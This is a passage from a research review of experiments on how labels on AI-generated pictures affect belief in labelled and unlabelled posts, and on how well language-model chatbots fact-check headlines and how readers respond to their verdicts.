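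The effect of labels depended on their design, wording, timing and source, and a badly designed label could have no effect or backfire. The modest average reduction mentioned earlier is of limited use for choosing between labels because it combines notices that content is AI-generated with notices that it may mislead. It also applies only to misinformation, so it leaves out the loss of belief in accurate content that Altay and Gilardi found.

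The panel also found that in recent years people have become more sceptical of AI-generated pictures and videos but more inclined to believe AI-generated text. A label on an obviously artificial picture adds little to what viewers already suspect. Readers may now need the most help with false text, but an AI label on text reduces belief in true claims by the same small amount as in false ones.

Effects can vary even between topics in the same experiment. *No easy fix to countering AI generated visual disinformation* compared AI labels with community notes on AI-made pictures about climate change and immigration, and found that labelling had a limited effect overall. For the immigration pictures, community notes worked best, especially among people with strong anti-migrant views. Notes may have worked better for these people because, unlike AI labels, notes can give a reason to think the claim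 is wrong.

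## Experiments on unlabelled content shown beside AI labels

An AI label on one picture can make the unlabelled pictures around it seem slightly more real, much as a fact-checker's warning does for untagged headlines. The evidence is clearer for genuine photographs than for unlabelled fakes. In one experiment, AI labels also made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made photographs. Even perfect AI labelling would leave those photographs unlabelled.

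### Real photographs and unlabelled fakes

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, used much the same design as Pennycook and colleagues' accuracy experiment, but with pictures. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users twelve mock posts in random order. Six contained news photographs of real events. The other six contained AI-made or AI-altered pictures that had circulated online and that fact-checkers at the German news agency DPA had debunked, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. A control group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six fakes, chosen at random for each participant, carried a label. The label was "AI-generated" in one group and "Misleading" in the other, where a line of text added that the post contained AI-made media and might mislead.

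Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened, on a scale that the researchers converted to run from 0 to 1. The label "AI-generated" lowered a picture's rating by 0.091, and "Misleading" lowered it by 0.093. Ratings of unlabelled pictures rose by 0.019 when other pictures had labels (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.031). The direct effect and the spillover are both larger than in the headline experiment, but the spillover is about a fifth of the direct effect instead of a third.

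The average rating of real photographs rose by 0.024, which was statistically significant, and that of unlabelled fakes rose by 0.011, which was not. The difference between the two gains was not significant either, so the results do not establish that the labels reassured people only about real photographs. Pawelczyk and colleagues say their sample was too small to settle the question, which is important because a gain for real photographs is an improvement. Taking the estimates at face value, the labels lowered the average rating of all six fakes by about 0.04 and raised that of the real photographs by 0.024, so the gap between them widened by about 0.06.

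A reader who knew what share of the fakes had labels, and reasoned from it, would have reacted far more strongly to a missing label. In the label groups, all of the real photographs and half of the fakes had no label, so a missing label should have doubled the odds that a picture was real. Someone who gave a picture an even chance of being real should have moved to 67%, and someone who was already 80% sure should have moved to 89%. If we treat the ratings as probabilities, a rise of 0.019 from an even chance would fit a belief that the platform labels about 7% of AI-made pictures. Pawelczyk and colleagues did not tell participants how many fakes had labels, so some may have assumed a figure that low, and others may have drawn no conclusion from a missing label.

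The published spillover may be slightly too low. The researchers' equation counts everybody in the label groups as having seen a label, but with a random order about a quarter of the unlabelled pictures come before the first label. Leaving those out would raise the estimate to about 0.025. (Elsewhere the paper describes a measure that starts only after the first label, and then no correction is necessary.)

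The "Misleading" and "AI-generated" labels worked equally well on the pictures that carried them, perhaps because the small print under "Misleading" also mentioned AI. Pawelczyk and colleagues had predicted that "Misleading" would raise belief in unlabelled pictures more than "AI-generated" would. Their reported test compares the labels' direct effects, and their spillover estimate combines the two groups, so neither shows whether this prediction was right.

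The participants were also unusually good at using the internet. They rated their internet skills at 4.3 out of 5, and most had a degree. Their average age was 31, and only 20 of the 877 were 55 or over. Older participants and those with weaker skills found the fakes more believable. Labels might affect less experienced users differently, although the researchers found no sign of this in their sample.

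### False claims beside real photographs

Pawelczyk and colleagues call their outcome perceived authenticity, but they asked participants about the event, not the picture. Every fake in their experiment showed something that had not happened, and every photograph showed something that had, so the gain of 0.019 could come from believing that the picture was real, that the event was real, or both. Separating these explanations requires testing false claims with real photographs and true claims with AI-made pictures.

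In April 2025, Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union 24 posts, six for each combination of true or false claim and human-made or AI-made picture. For example, a false claim about a previously unknown species at Chernobyl came with a human-made photograph, and a true claim that Lady Gaga would appear in the television series *Wednesday* came with an AI-made picture. Participants answered a yes-or-no question about the claim in each post.

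A control group saw no labels. In the labelling group, all twelve AI-made pictures were labelled "AI-Generated". In the mislabelling group, four of the twelve AI-made pictures had no label, and four of the twelve human-made ones were wrongly labelled as AI-generated. The researchers told both label groups that the platform used a system to label images that might be AI-generated.

They expected one of three outcomes. Labels might remind people to think about whether claims are true, which would improve judgements of every post. They might make people examine only the labelled posts more carefully, which would improve judgements of both true and false claims with AI-made pictures. Or people might take the label to mean "false" and its absence to mean "true".

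The results fit the last of these best. The table shows how often a typical participant would call a typical claim true. The percentages are calculated from the rounded odds ratios in the researchers' regression, so each could be off by a point or two.

| | No labels | All AI-made pictures labelled | Some labels wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claim, human-made picture | 35% | 37% | 35% |
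| False claim, human-made picture | 28% | 32% | 31% |
| True claim, AI-made picture | 45% | 37% | 42% |
| False claim, AI-made picture | 16% | 12% | 16% |

The researchers' main tests combined the two label groups and compared them with the control group. Labels made people believe fewer false claims with AI-made pictures, which is the effect lawmakers want. They also made people believe fewer true claims with AI-made pictures and more false claims with human-made ones. All three changes were statistically significant. Belief in true claims with human-made pictures did not clearly change.

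When every AI-made picture was labelled, belief in false claims fell by four or five points if the picture was AI-made and rose by about four if it was human-made, so average belief in false claims stayed at about 22%. Average belief in true claims fell from 40% to 37%.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that the harm may be an implied truth effect combined with a misunderstanding of the label. If people assume that the platform labels whatever is false, they will take a missing label as a sign that the picture's caption is true. They also suggest that AI labels draw attention to the dangers of AI, leaving people less alert to older tricks such as using a photograph out of context. The data do not clearly favour either explanation. An implied truth effect should also have raised belief in true claims with human-made pictures, and belief in these barely changed. But with only six posts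 of each kind, one or two unusual posts could have obscured an increase.

The loss of belief in true claims may matter less outside the laboratory, at least for now, because few news organisations illustrate stories with realistic AI-made pictures. The researchers could not find enough true posts with such pictures, so they took false posts that had them and rewrote the captions to be true. Participants may have wondered why anyone would need AI to illustrate a real event, and taken the label as a reason for doubt.

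### Sensitivity and response bias

The percentage of correct answers can be a poor measure of judgement, because someone who calls everything false gets every false claim right. Höltervennhoff and colleagues therefore also used signal detection theory, which separates two parts of a judgement. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a person can tell true claims from false ones. Response bias, written c, is how inclined they are to call any claim false. If H is the share of true claims a person accepts and F is the share of false claims they accept, then

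d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1. A person who is only guessing has a d′ of 0, and a person who doesn't lean towards "true" or "false" has a c of 0.

Suppose someone accepts 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones, which gives them a d′ of about 0.5 and a c of 0. They then become more suspicious and accept only 40% of true claims and 23% of false ones. Their c rises to about 0.5, but their d′ stays about the same because they can still tell true claims from false ones as well as before. Discernment, the difference between the two shares, falls from 20 points to 17, which makes them look slightly worse at telling the claims apart.

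In the experiment, average d′ was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. At the average response bias, also 0.47, this means accepting roughly 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones without labels, and 40% and 25% with them. The loss is very small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), so it does not justify concluding that labels make people noticeably worse judges. But there was no sign of the improvement that labels are supposed to bring. Response bias did not differ significantly between the groups, so the labels did not make people more suspicious of the posts as a whole. The labels also did not change how confident people felt in their answers.

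The labels could hardly have improved d′ in this experiment, because true and false claims were equally common among both labelled and unlabelled posts. The label carried no information about truth, so relying on it only added noise to people's judgement. In Pennycook and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, an untagged headline was more likely to be true. Judging truth by the label could also improve people's judgement on a platform where AI-made posts are false more often than others and deceivers do not evade the labels. Höltervennhoff and colleagues' results show that people use the label this way, but how much this harms their judgement depends on the mix of posts in the feed.

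### Missing and wrong labels

The mislabelling group resembles real platforms more closely than the labelling group does, because on real platforms some AI-made pictures have no label and some real photographs have one. Participants in the mislabelling group believed more of the claims with AI-made pictures, whether true or false, than participants in the labelling group, as we would expect if they relied on labels and a third of the labels were missing. For claims with human-made pictures, the two groups did not differ significantly. Sensitivity was about the same in both groups, which makes sense because the label was equally uninformative about truth in each.

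With a third of the labels missing, belief in false claims with AI-made pictures was 16%, the same as with no labels. That figure averages four labelled pictures and two unlabelled ones for each participant. If the remaining labels worked as well as they did in the labelling group, belief in the two unlabelled fakes must have risen to about 24%, which would be a large spillover. Alternatively, participants may have noticed the mistakes and trusted the labels less, in which case belief in the unlabelled fakes need not have risen at all. Comparing the labelled and unlabelled fakes within this group would help to decide between these explanations.

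Participants were bad at recognising mistakes. In the mislabelling group, 72% thought they had seen AI-made pictures without a label, but so did 67% of the labelling group, where every AI-made picture had one. In the mislabelling group, 53% thought that some human-made pictures had been wrongly labelled, compared with 49% in the labelling group. Being asked about mistakes may have made participants suspect them, but the small differences between the groups suggest that real mistakes did little to damage trust in the labels. They also suggest that people can rely on a labelling system even if they suspect it misses some AI-made pictures.

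People say they would be less forgiving. Before the survey, Höltervennhoff and colleagues held five focus groups with 18 people, many of whom said seeing mislabelled pictures would make them lose confidence in the labels. A few said they would lose it faster if the platform missed an obvious fake. A detector might well miss a picture that looks artificial to any viewer, so these participants were judging the system by the wrong cases. Missing convincing fakes would create the most false confidence, but viewers would not notice these mistakes and so would not hold them against the platform.

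Half of the focus group participants worried more about unlabelled fakes than about wrongly labelled photographs, because fakes can misinform people and cause confusion or fear. A few also thought a wrongly labelled photograph would be easier to prove genuine, for example with other pictures of the same event. But one group agreed that a wrong label on a historic photograph could make people doubt that the event happened. In the survey, 48% considered the two errors equally bad, 34% considered a missing label worse and 17% considered a wrong label worse. Still, 76% of participants in the label groups wanted such labels on real platforms.

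### Reassurance and suspicion

The largest of these studies is *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which reports two survey experiments with 11,044 people who evaluated political news posts. Labels made AI-generated pictures seem less authentic. They also reduced belief in the posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found a similar effect for labelled true claims. When only some content had labels, the unlabelled content seemed more authentic.

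The reported spillover affected judgments of authenticity but not belief in the claims, though the researchers had raised the possibility of both. An effect on authenticity alone would fit the two-step inference from origin to truth, with part of the effect lost at the second step. It would also be less worrying, because what matters most about a fake flood picture is whether people believe there was a flood. But Höltervennhoff and colleagues found an effect on belief in claims, and Pawelczyk and colleagues' question about events was closer to truth than to origin.

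Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, found almost no spillover from labelled images to unlabelled ones. In their first experiment, AI labels strongly affected where people thought political images came from. People thought humans had been less involved in making labelled images, whether or not AI had made them. The labels did not affect how truthful people found the images or how likely they said they were to engage with them. A second experiment tested whether seeing labelled AI-made images made later, unlabelled ones seem more human-made. The total effect was close to zero.

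Sanderson and colleagues attribute this to two opposite effects of about the same size. Labels on some images implied that later unlabelled ones were authentic, but they also made people more suspicious of images in general. This is the offsetting effect described earlier for the Bayesian model, in which a lower prior hides the reassurance from a missing label. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is stronger for the total effect than for its division into two parts, because researchers can randomly assign who sees labels but usually not who becomes suspicious. Suspicious people may differ from others in ways that affect how they judge images.

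The table compares the four studies. "Points" are percentage points from the earlier calculation for the labelling group.

| Study | Sample | Share of AI-made pictures labelled | Outcome | Direct effect | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | 877 German Instagram users | 50% | Whether the event happened (0 to 1) | −0.09 | +0.019 overall; +0.024 for real photographs; +0.011 for fakes (not significant) |
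| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | 1,354 people in the US and EU | 100% or 67% | Whether the claim is true (yes or no) | About −5 points for false claims and −8 for true ones | About +4 points for false claims with human-made pictures; no clear change for true ones |
| *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* | 11,044 survey participants | Some | Authenticity, belief and sharing | All lower, even for true claims | Higher authenticity |
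| Sanderson and colleagues | Participants in two online experiments | Some | Whether a human made the image; truthfulness; engagement | Less human involvement; no change in truthfulness or engagement | Near zero for unlabelled AI-made images |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Neither Sanderson and colleagues, who measured the spillover on AI-made images, nor Pawelczyk and colleagues found a significant gain for unlabelled fakes. The clearest gains in the two German-led experiments were for human-made pictures. A Bayesian reader who considered only the missing label would give every unlabelled picture the same extra credit, but people can also examine the picture. Someone who has just seen several AI labels may be more likely to notice a visible flaw in a fake, which would cancel the reassurance for fakes but not for real photographs.

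Participants' prior knowledge may also explain some of the difference. Höltervennhoff and colleagues told their control group that some posts might contain AI-generated images, which gave that group a reason for suspicion even without labels. Labels could then add less suspicion, and any reassurance would have been easier to detect. The same may be true of people who already know that their feeds are full of AI-made pictures. If so, the balance that Sanderson and colleagues found would shift towards reassurance as AI-made pictures become more familiar.

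AI labels on text may have no spillover effect on unlabelled text. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that Altay and Gilardi did not find one when they put AI labels on headlines. People expect a human to write a headline but do not treat human authorship as evidence that it is true, so a missing AI label gives them little reason to believe the story. Photographs differ because one that is not AI-made looks like proof of what it shows.

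### Break-even coverage for AI labels

Pawelczyk and colleagues' direct effect of 0.092 and spillover of 0.019 give a break-even coverage of 17%. If a smaller share of fakes were labelled, labels would increase average belief in fakes. Allowing for uncertainty in the spillover alone gives a range of 6% to 25%. Strictly, the formula should use the spillover on unlabelled fakes, because greater belief in real photographs is not a harm. That spillover is estimated at 0.011, which lowers break-even coverage to 11%.

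Platforms seem to do better than that, since Rijsbosch and colleagues found AI labels on 33% of the deepfakes in their sample of posts on risky topics. With that share labelled, average belief in fakes would be about 0.018 lower than without labels, even with the larger spillover.

Pawelczyk and colleagues object to judging the spillover only by its size relative to the direct effect. A small rise in belief could do real damage if it applies to many unlabelled fakes. The break-even formula already includes the number of unlabelled fakes, but it is based on all fakes being equally harmful. At 33% coverage, with the larger spillover, labels would do more harm than good if belief in an unlabelled fake did more than 2.4 times as much damage as the same belief in a labelled one. That could happen if most labelled fakes were harmless jokes while people making seriously deceptive fakes removed the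 metadata.

More importantly, these figures leave out false claims with human-made pictures. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment, such claims gained about as much belief as labelled false claims lost, so labels had to cover close to 50% of all false posts to break even. The experiment used equal numbers of AI-made and human-made pictures, so labelling every AI-made picture covered exactly 50%. On a platform where most false posts use old or cropped photographs, the same effects would make even perfect AI labelling increase belief in false posts overall. This estimate depends on twelve false posts and rounded coefficients, so it is not a forecast for any platform, but it is a reason to run more experiments with this design.

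### Labels for human-made pictures

If labels on AI-made pictures make unlabelled pictures seem more credible, a platform could also label pictures that are definitely human-made. Such a label would be the counterpart of the "TRUE" stamp, which removed the implied truth effect in Pennycook and colleagues' sharing experiment. Pawelczyk and colleagues propose testing a "Human-made" or "Verified" label alongside AI labels, but did not include one in their study. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also recommend looking for ways to certify authentic content, and mention that YouTube already displays "Captured with a camera" in a video's description if the metadata confirms it.

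In the Bayesian model, such labels would work if human-made pictures were labelled at the same rate as AI-made ones. In the earlier invented feed, where 40% of items were AI-made, labelling a third of each kind would leave 40% of the unlabelled items AI-made, the same as in the whole feed, so viewers could infer nothing about origin from a missing label. In practice the rates would probably differ, because a camera has to record the metadata and every app along the way has to preserve it, so many genuine photographs would go unlabelled. If viewers came to expect a label on every real picture, they might start to doubt photographs from older phones, or from witnesses who removed the metadata for their own safety.

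A label for human-made pictures could also make false captions more convincing. An old photograph of a flood in another country would correctly carry the notice "Captured with a camera", even if its caption says the flood happened today. People in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment already believed such posts more when the picture had no AI label, and a positive notice would presumably strengthen the effect. The researchers cite an experiment by Feng and colleagues in which people confused the credibility of provenance information with that of the content. A "TRUE" stamp on a headline avoids this problem because it refers to the claim.

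Platforms could explain that an AI label describes a picture's origin, not whether the claim is true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend this, and call for research into whether warning people about the labels' side effects would prevent them. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* points out that Pennycook and colleagues still found an implied truth effect after explaining the labelling policy to participants. But that explanation said that fact-checkers had checked three-quarters of the headlines, which gave participants a good reason to trust the unmarked ones. Telling people that a platform misses most AI-made pictures and does not check captions would give them a reason not to trust unlabelled content.

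## Experiments in which a model judges the headline

A language model can check far more headlines than human fact-checkers can, but it makes different mistakes. In the first large experiment with such a model, its verdicts did not help readers tell true headlines from false ones. Newer models are much better at recognising true headlines, but readers still tend to follow a model's verdict when it is wrong.

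### An early test with ChatGPT

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5 whether each of 40 political headlines was likely to be true. It labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse on the 20 true headlines, where it labelled three true and four false and was unsure about 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalyses these data and puts the model's accuracy at 52%, because it counts every unsure answer as wrong. The model was right in 84% of its 25 clear verdicts.

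The researchers then asked 2,159 Americans either whether they believed each headline or whether they would share it. A control group saw only the headlines. A second group also saw ChatGPT's answer below each one, a third could click to see it, and a fourth saw fact-checks by humans. Among people who saw all of ChatGPT's answers, discernment in belief fell by 4.5 percentage points, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The human fact-checks raised it by 18.1 points.

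The comparison with human fact-checks was uneven. Those fact-checks gave a clear and correct verdict on every headline and commented on the publisher's reputation, and the researchers collected that group's data a year later. The gain from human fact-checks also came almost entirely from true headlines. The share of people who believed those rose by 15.6 percentage points, while belief in false headlines barely changed. ChatGPT confirmed only three true headlines, so it had little chance of producing a similar gain. A platform that shows only warnings would also miss most of that gain, even with perfect fact-checkers.

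The table compares the people who saw all of ChatGPT's answers with the control group, in percentage points.

| Headline and ChatGPT's verdict | Number of headlines | Change in belief | Change in sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, called true | 3 | Not significant | +11.1 |
| True, unsure | 13 | Not significant | Not significant |
| True, called false | 4 | −12.8 | Not significant |
| False, called false | 18 | Not significant | Not significant |
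| False, unsure | 2 | +9.1 | +9.8 |

The rise for the two false headlines in the last row looks like an implied truth effect. Someone who has seen ChatGPT label many headlines false may take "unsure" to mean that it found nothing wrong. That inference would usually have been right, since 13 of the 15 headlines with an unsure verdict were true. But those 13 showed no measurable rise, and two headlines are too few to tell whether this explanation is correct.

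People who could choose whether to see the model's answers tended to open nearly all of them or very few. About half opened an average of 37 out of 40, and the rest opened seven or eight. Those who opened an answer that correctly labelled a headline false were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than those who left it closed. People who opened an answer were also more willing to share the headline, whatever the verdict.

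DeVerna and colleagues did not randomly assign who opened an answer, so we can't conclude that the right answers misled those who did. They suspect that many of these people had already made up their minds and wanted confirmation. They did randomly assign who had the option to open an answer, and having it lowered discernment in belief by only 0.3 points. But many people who asked about a false headline and got the right answer evidently still believed the headline, which limits what fact-checks on request can achieve.

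### Newer models

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) gave 705 Americans a chatbot that used GPT-5.1 and could search the web. One version drew on left-leaning news outlets and the other on right-leaning ones. Depending on the version and the experiment, the chatbot correctly judged 85% to 91% of false headlines and 80% to 91% of true ones, so it largely lacked the older model's main weakness.

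Participants rated their trust in eight headlines on a five-point scale, asked the chatbot about each, and rated their trust again. The table shows the average change.

| Headline and chatbot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True, "unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
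| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False, "unverifiable" | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A wrong verdict on a true headline made participants' ratings less accurate by about as much as a correct verdict made them more accurate. Wrong verdicts on false headlines swayed participants somewhat less. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, since some participants may have followed the chatbot because they thought the researchers expected it, and no group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot.

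The accuracy figures probably overstate the chatbot's ability to judge headlines. The false headlines came from fact-checking sites, and He and colleagues instructed the chatbot to cite such sites where possible, so it could often look up the answer.

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated on its six-point scale, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They scored the models with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds the claims that deserve each rating and doesn't give that rating to others. Models without web search or special reasoning abilities scored between about 0.1 and 0.3, while random guessing would score about 0.16. Reasoning helped little, and web search helped moderately.

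The best model scored 0.90 when the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles. But each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and the database covered the claims in the test. So the high score mostly shows that a model can find a published verdict and repeat it. That would be useful for labelling new copies of an old rumour, but not for judging a claim that nobody has checked. The test also used models such as GPT-4o and o1, which are now well behind the best.

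Professional fact-checkers often disagree about the posts that people ask chatbots about. *@Grok Is This True?*, a preprint by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, compared the ratings of two chatbots on X with those of human fact-checkers for 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. In a later version with 188 posts, which Wack and Warren describe, the figures were 57.9% for Grok and 59.3% for the fact-checkers. On such posts, 60% agreement with fact-checkers could therefore be close to the best any labeller can achieve.

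### The name on the verdict

To find out whether people mind a machine doing the labelling, researchers have to keep the verdict the same and change only its stated source. Yaqub and colleagues did this in the 2020 experiment mentioned earlier, in which fact-checkers' labels deterred sharing most. NYU Tandon's *Researchers find that red-flagging misinformation could slow the spread of fake news* reports about 1,500 participants. Seo and colleagues similarly found in a 2019 experiment that people trusted warnings from fact-checkers more than those from machines.

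Later results are less favourable to fact-checkers. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* describes an experiment that Benjamin Horne ran in May 2023 with 2,049 American users of Facebook and Twitter. Each participant saw four true posts and four false ones. All the false posts carried a warning, except in the control group, and the warning named a different source in each of the other groups. The table shows how far the warnings lowered ratings of the false posts, on scales from −1 to 1.

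| Named source | Fall in trust | Fall in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.144 | 0.064 |
| Fact-checkers | 0.121 | 0.070 |
| Other users | 0.111 | 0.044 |
| The platform | 0.100 | 0.069 |

None of the differences between the sources was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The source mattered more to participants with little trust in news organisations. The AI warning lowered their trust in false posts by 0.47 standard deviations, and the fact-checkers' warning lowered it by 0.21. An AI labeller might therefore reach some of the readers who discount fact-checkers, though it could lose them if a politician they like attacked it.

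People's willingness to accept a machine's verdict shows no steady trend, though ChatGPT's release in late 2022 may have increased it. In *Fact Checking Chatbot* (2024), a study of messaging apps, people followed labels from AI more than those from other sources. In *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI* (Zhang, Fang and Pan, 2026), 480 participants rated AI fact-checks lower in quality than human ones, though they thought better of fact-checks that a human and an AI had made together.

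A low opinion of AI fact-checks does not necessarily make them less effective. Chae and Tewksbury (2024), in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, ran three experiments with 3,978 people and found that fact-checks still improved discernment when readers knew that AI was involved. People can also hold conflicting opinions of AI fact-checkers. Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, found that trust depended on how objective and precise people thought the system was and on how much they thought it lacked human judgement.

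A model's name can have political associations that the term "AI" lacks. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks changed beliefs about as much as professional ones do in other studies. When participants knew which model had written the fact-check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok but not to Perplexity. A study by He and colleagues used unnamed chatbots and found that their perceived politics made only a small difference, and only for true headlines that were politically distant from the participant.

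Partisans can also distrust a correction because of what it says, whoever issues it. In a study of 645 Americans, summarised by the Institute for Public Relations, participants found fact-checks less credible when the checks corrected negative claims about the other party.

### How accurate readers think the model is

In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) varied only what participants were told about the accuracy of an automated fact-checker. Everyone read a false claim that a fall in gun ownership had given Kentucky its lowest rate of violent crime in 50 years, followed by the same correction from the fact-checker. Some then read that the system was 67% accurate and others that it was 97% accurate. The 97% group believed the claim about half a point less on a seven-point scale. In the 67% group, belief also depended more on participants' views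 about guns and politics.

In a separate experiment without this information, participants guessed on average that the system would be 70% accurate, but their guesses varied widely. A company could therefore make its model's warnings more persuasive by advertising high accuracy, without improving the model. This would presumably also give readers more confidence in headlines that carry no warning.

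### Prior warnings and conversations

*Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024) tested warnings that people read before seeing misinformation, rather than verdicts on a post. The study involved Washington University in St. Louis and made the news in October 2026. Before the 2024 US election, 4,293 registered voters read an article promoting one of five election myths, such as widespread voter fraud. Half had first read an AI-written article against that myth, and the others had first read an AI-written article about returning to the office.

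Among participants who had not read the warning, average confidence in the myth rose from 4.89 to 5.32 on a scale from 0 to 10. Among those who had, it barely changed, from 4.85 to 4.78. A smaller difference remained a week later. Articles that humans had reviewed worked no better than those that AI had written alone. The study shows that a model can write effective warnings about known myths, but not how well it can decide which new posts are false. It did not test labels or conversations.

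*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* tested conversations with chatbots that ran on the same prompt but introduced themselves differently. Conversations with a supposed human, such as a journalist, lowered confidence in a conspiracy theory by 13.8 points more than a control condition did. Conversations with a chatbot that participants knew was AI lowered it by about 7.9 points. The stated identity mattered more here than in most of the label experiments, perhaps because people give more weight to a conversation they think is with another person.

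### Speed and coverage

*Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (Wack, Duskin and Hodel, 2024) names three limits of human fact-checking. A model should do better on at least coverage and speed. Wack and Warren looked at 36,675 requests to Grok to verify a post and recovered an answer for 83% of them. The median answer took 59 seconds. Only 3.3% of the posts ended up with a displayed community note, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request.

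This comparison favours Grok, because the sample contains only posts that somebody had asked Grok about. It does not show what share of all false posts Grok covers. Grok's answer also appears as a reply to the person who asked, while a note appears on the post itself. A platform could pay to have a model check every post. In He and colleagues' experiments, web searches cost about six cents per headline.

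### Breaking news

DeVerna and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT failed to recognise true headlines partly because these were more recent than the false ones. A model without web search cannot confirm events after its training, and even one with web search may find only early and contradictory reports. Fact-checkers have this problem too, but they can delay a verdict, while a model that answers within a minute has to rely on what is already online.

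NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots in January 2026 on ten false claims that were spreading at the time. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) tested chatbots with 30 questions about Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. According to the headline, the chatbots "did surprisingly well".

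Both tests used false claims, so they cannot show how often a model wrongly rejects true reports of breaking news, which was the older ChatGPT's weakness. A proper test would give a model true and false claims within hours of their appearance and score its answers once the facts were clear. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* warns that performance could be worse on breaking news than on PolitiFact's mostly older claims, but did not measure the difference.

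### Errors across many headlines

Fact-checkers usually check only a few stories a day, which limits how many they can mislabel. A model that does not know about a real flood may put a warning on every true report of it. Readers who look at a second outlet to test the first warning will then find another from the same model, which looks like independent confirmation.

He and colleagues found that their chatbots gave highly consistent verdicts when different participants asked about the same headline. Such consistency is reassuring when the verdict is right, but it means asking again will seldom reveal a mistake. They did not measure whether mistakes cluster by event or topic, which matters more when judging a whole feed.

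A platform could use a second model to confirm each warning, but how much this helps depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. If each wrongly flags 45 of 900 true headlines (5%), requiring both to flag a headline would leave about two wrong warnings if their mistakes are independent, but all 45 if their mistakes are identical. In Wack and Warren's sample, when Perplexity reached a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. These figures show that the two models often differ, but not how often both are wrong, which could happen whenever they rely on the same bad search result.

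### Hedged verdicts

Models often give no clear verdict. Grok gave a mixed verdict on 20% of the posts it answered questions about and no verdict on another 2%. The 20% figure may be too high, because the model that coded the answers chose "mixed" more often than human coders did. Of the mixed cases that Perplexity could resolve, it judged 60% accurate.

It is unclear how readers interpret verdicts such as "unsure" and "unverifiable". "Unsure" raised belief in two false headlines in the older experiment, while "unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines in both of He and colleagues' experiments. The wording may explain the difference, since "unsure" describes the model's state and "unverifiable" suggests that no evidence exists. The ChatGPT answers were also longer explanations rather than one-word labels.

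If a platform that shows only warnings leaves these posts unlabelled, readers cannot distinguish them from posts the model has cleared, and may give them the same extra trust. A notice such as "Not yet verified" would avoid this, but a fifth of all posts might then carry one.

### Explanations

A model can explain each verdict, and a fluent explanation may persuade people who would ignore a bare label, even when the verdict is wrong. In the experiments by He et al., the chatbots always gave reasons, so the results do not show how much of the effect of a wrong verdict came from the explanation.

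*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations led people to accept more of a model's answers, including wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was lowest when people saw arguments both for and against the answer. But the study had only 25 people in each group and did not use headlines, so it gives little idea of how large the effect would be on a news feed.

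*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gave 208 people correct and incorrect AI verdicts on claims from fact-checking sites. Participants could open the documents behind each verdict and had to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. They called these documents their most useful source of information, whether or not the verdict was right. They used the documents less when they also had a written explanation.

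Participants could open the documents with one click and had up to five minutes for each claim. Readers of a feed have less patience. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people opened at least one of the sources behind a model's answers only 22% to 28% of the time. Often there is no source to open, since only 30% of Grok's answers in Wack and Warren's sample linked to or named one.

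### A thousand headlines

Suppose a feed contains 1,000 headlines, 100 of them false. Fact-checkers have time to check 30 suspicious ones, of which 20 turn out to be false. They put warnings on 19 of the false ones and none of the true ones. A model checks all 1,000 and flags 90% of the false headlines and 5% of the true ones. The last row uses ChatGPT 3.5's rates from the older experiment, where it judged 90% of false headlines and 20% of true ones to be false. The other numbers are invented.

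| Labeller | False headlines missed | True headlines wrongly tagged | Share of warnings that are wrong | Share of unlabelled headlines that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | 81 | 0 | 0% | 92% |
| Model with 5% false alarms | 10 | 45 | 33% | 99% |
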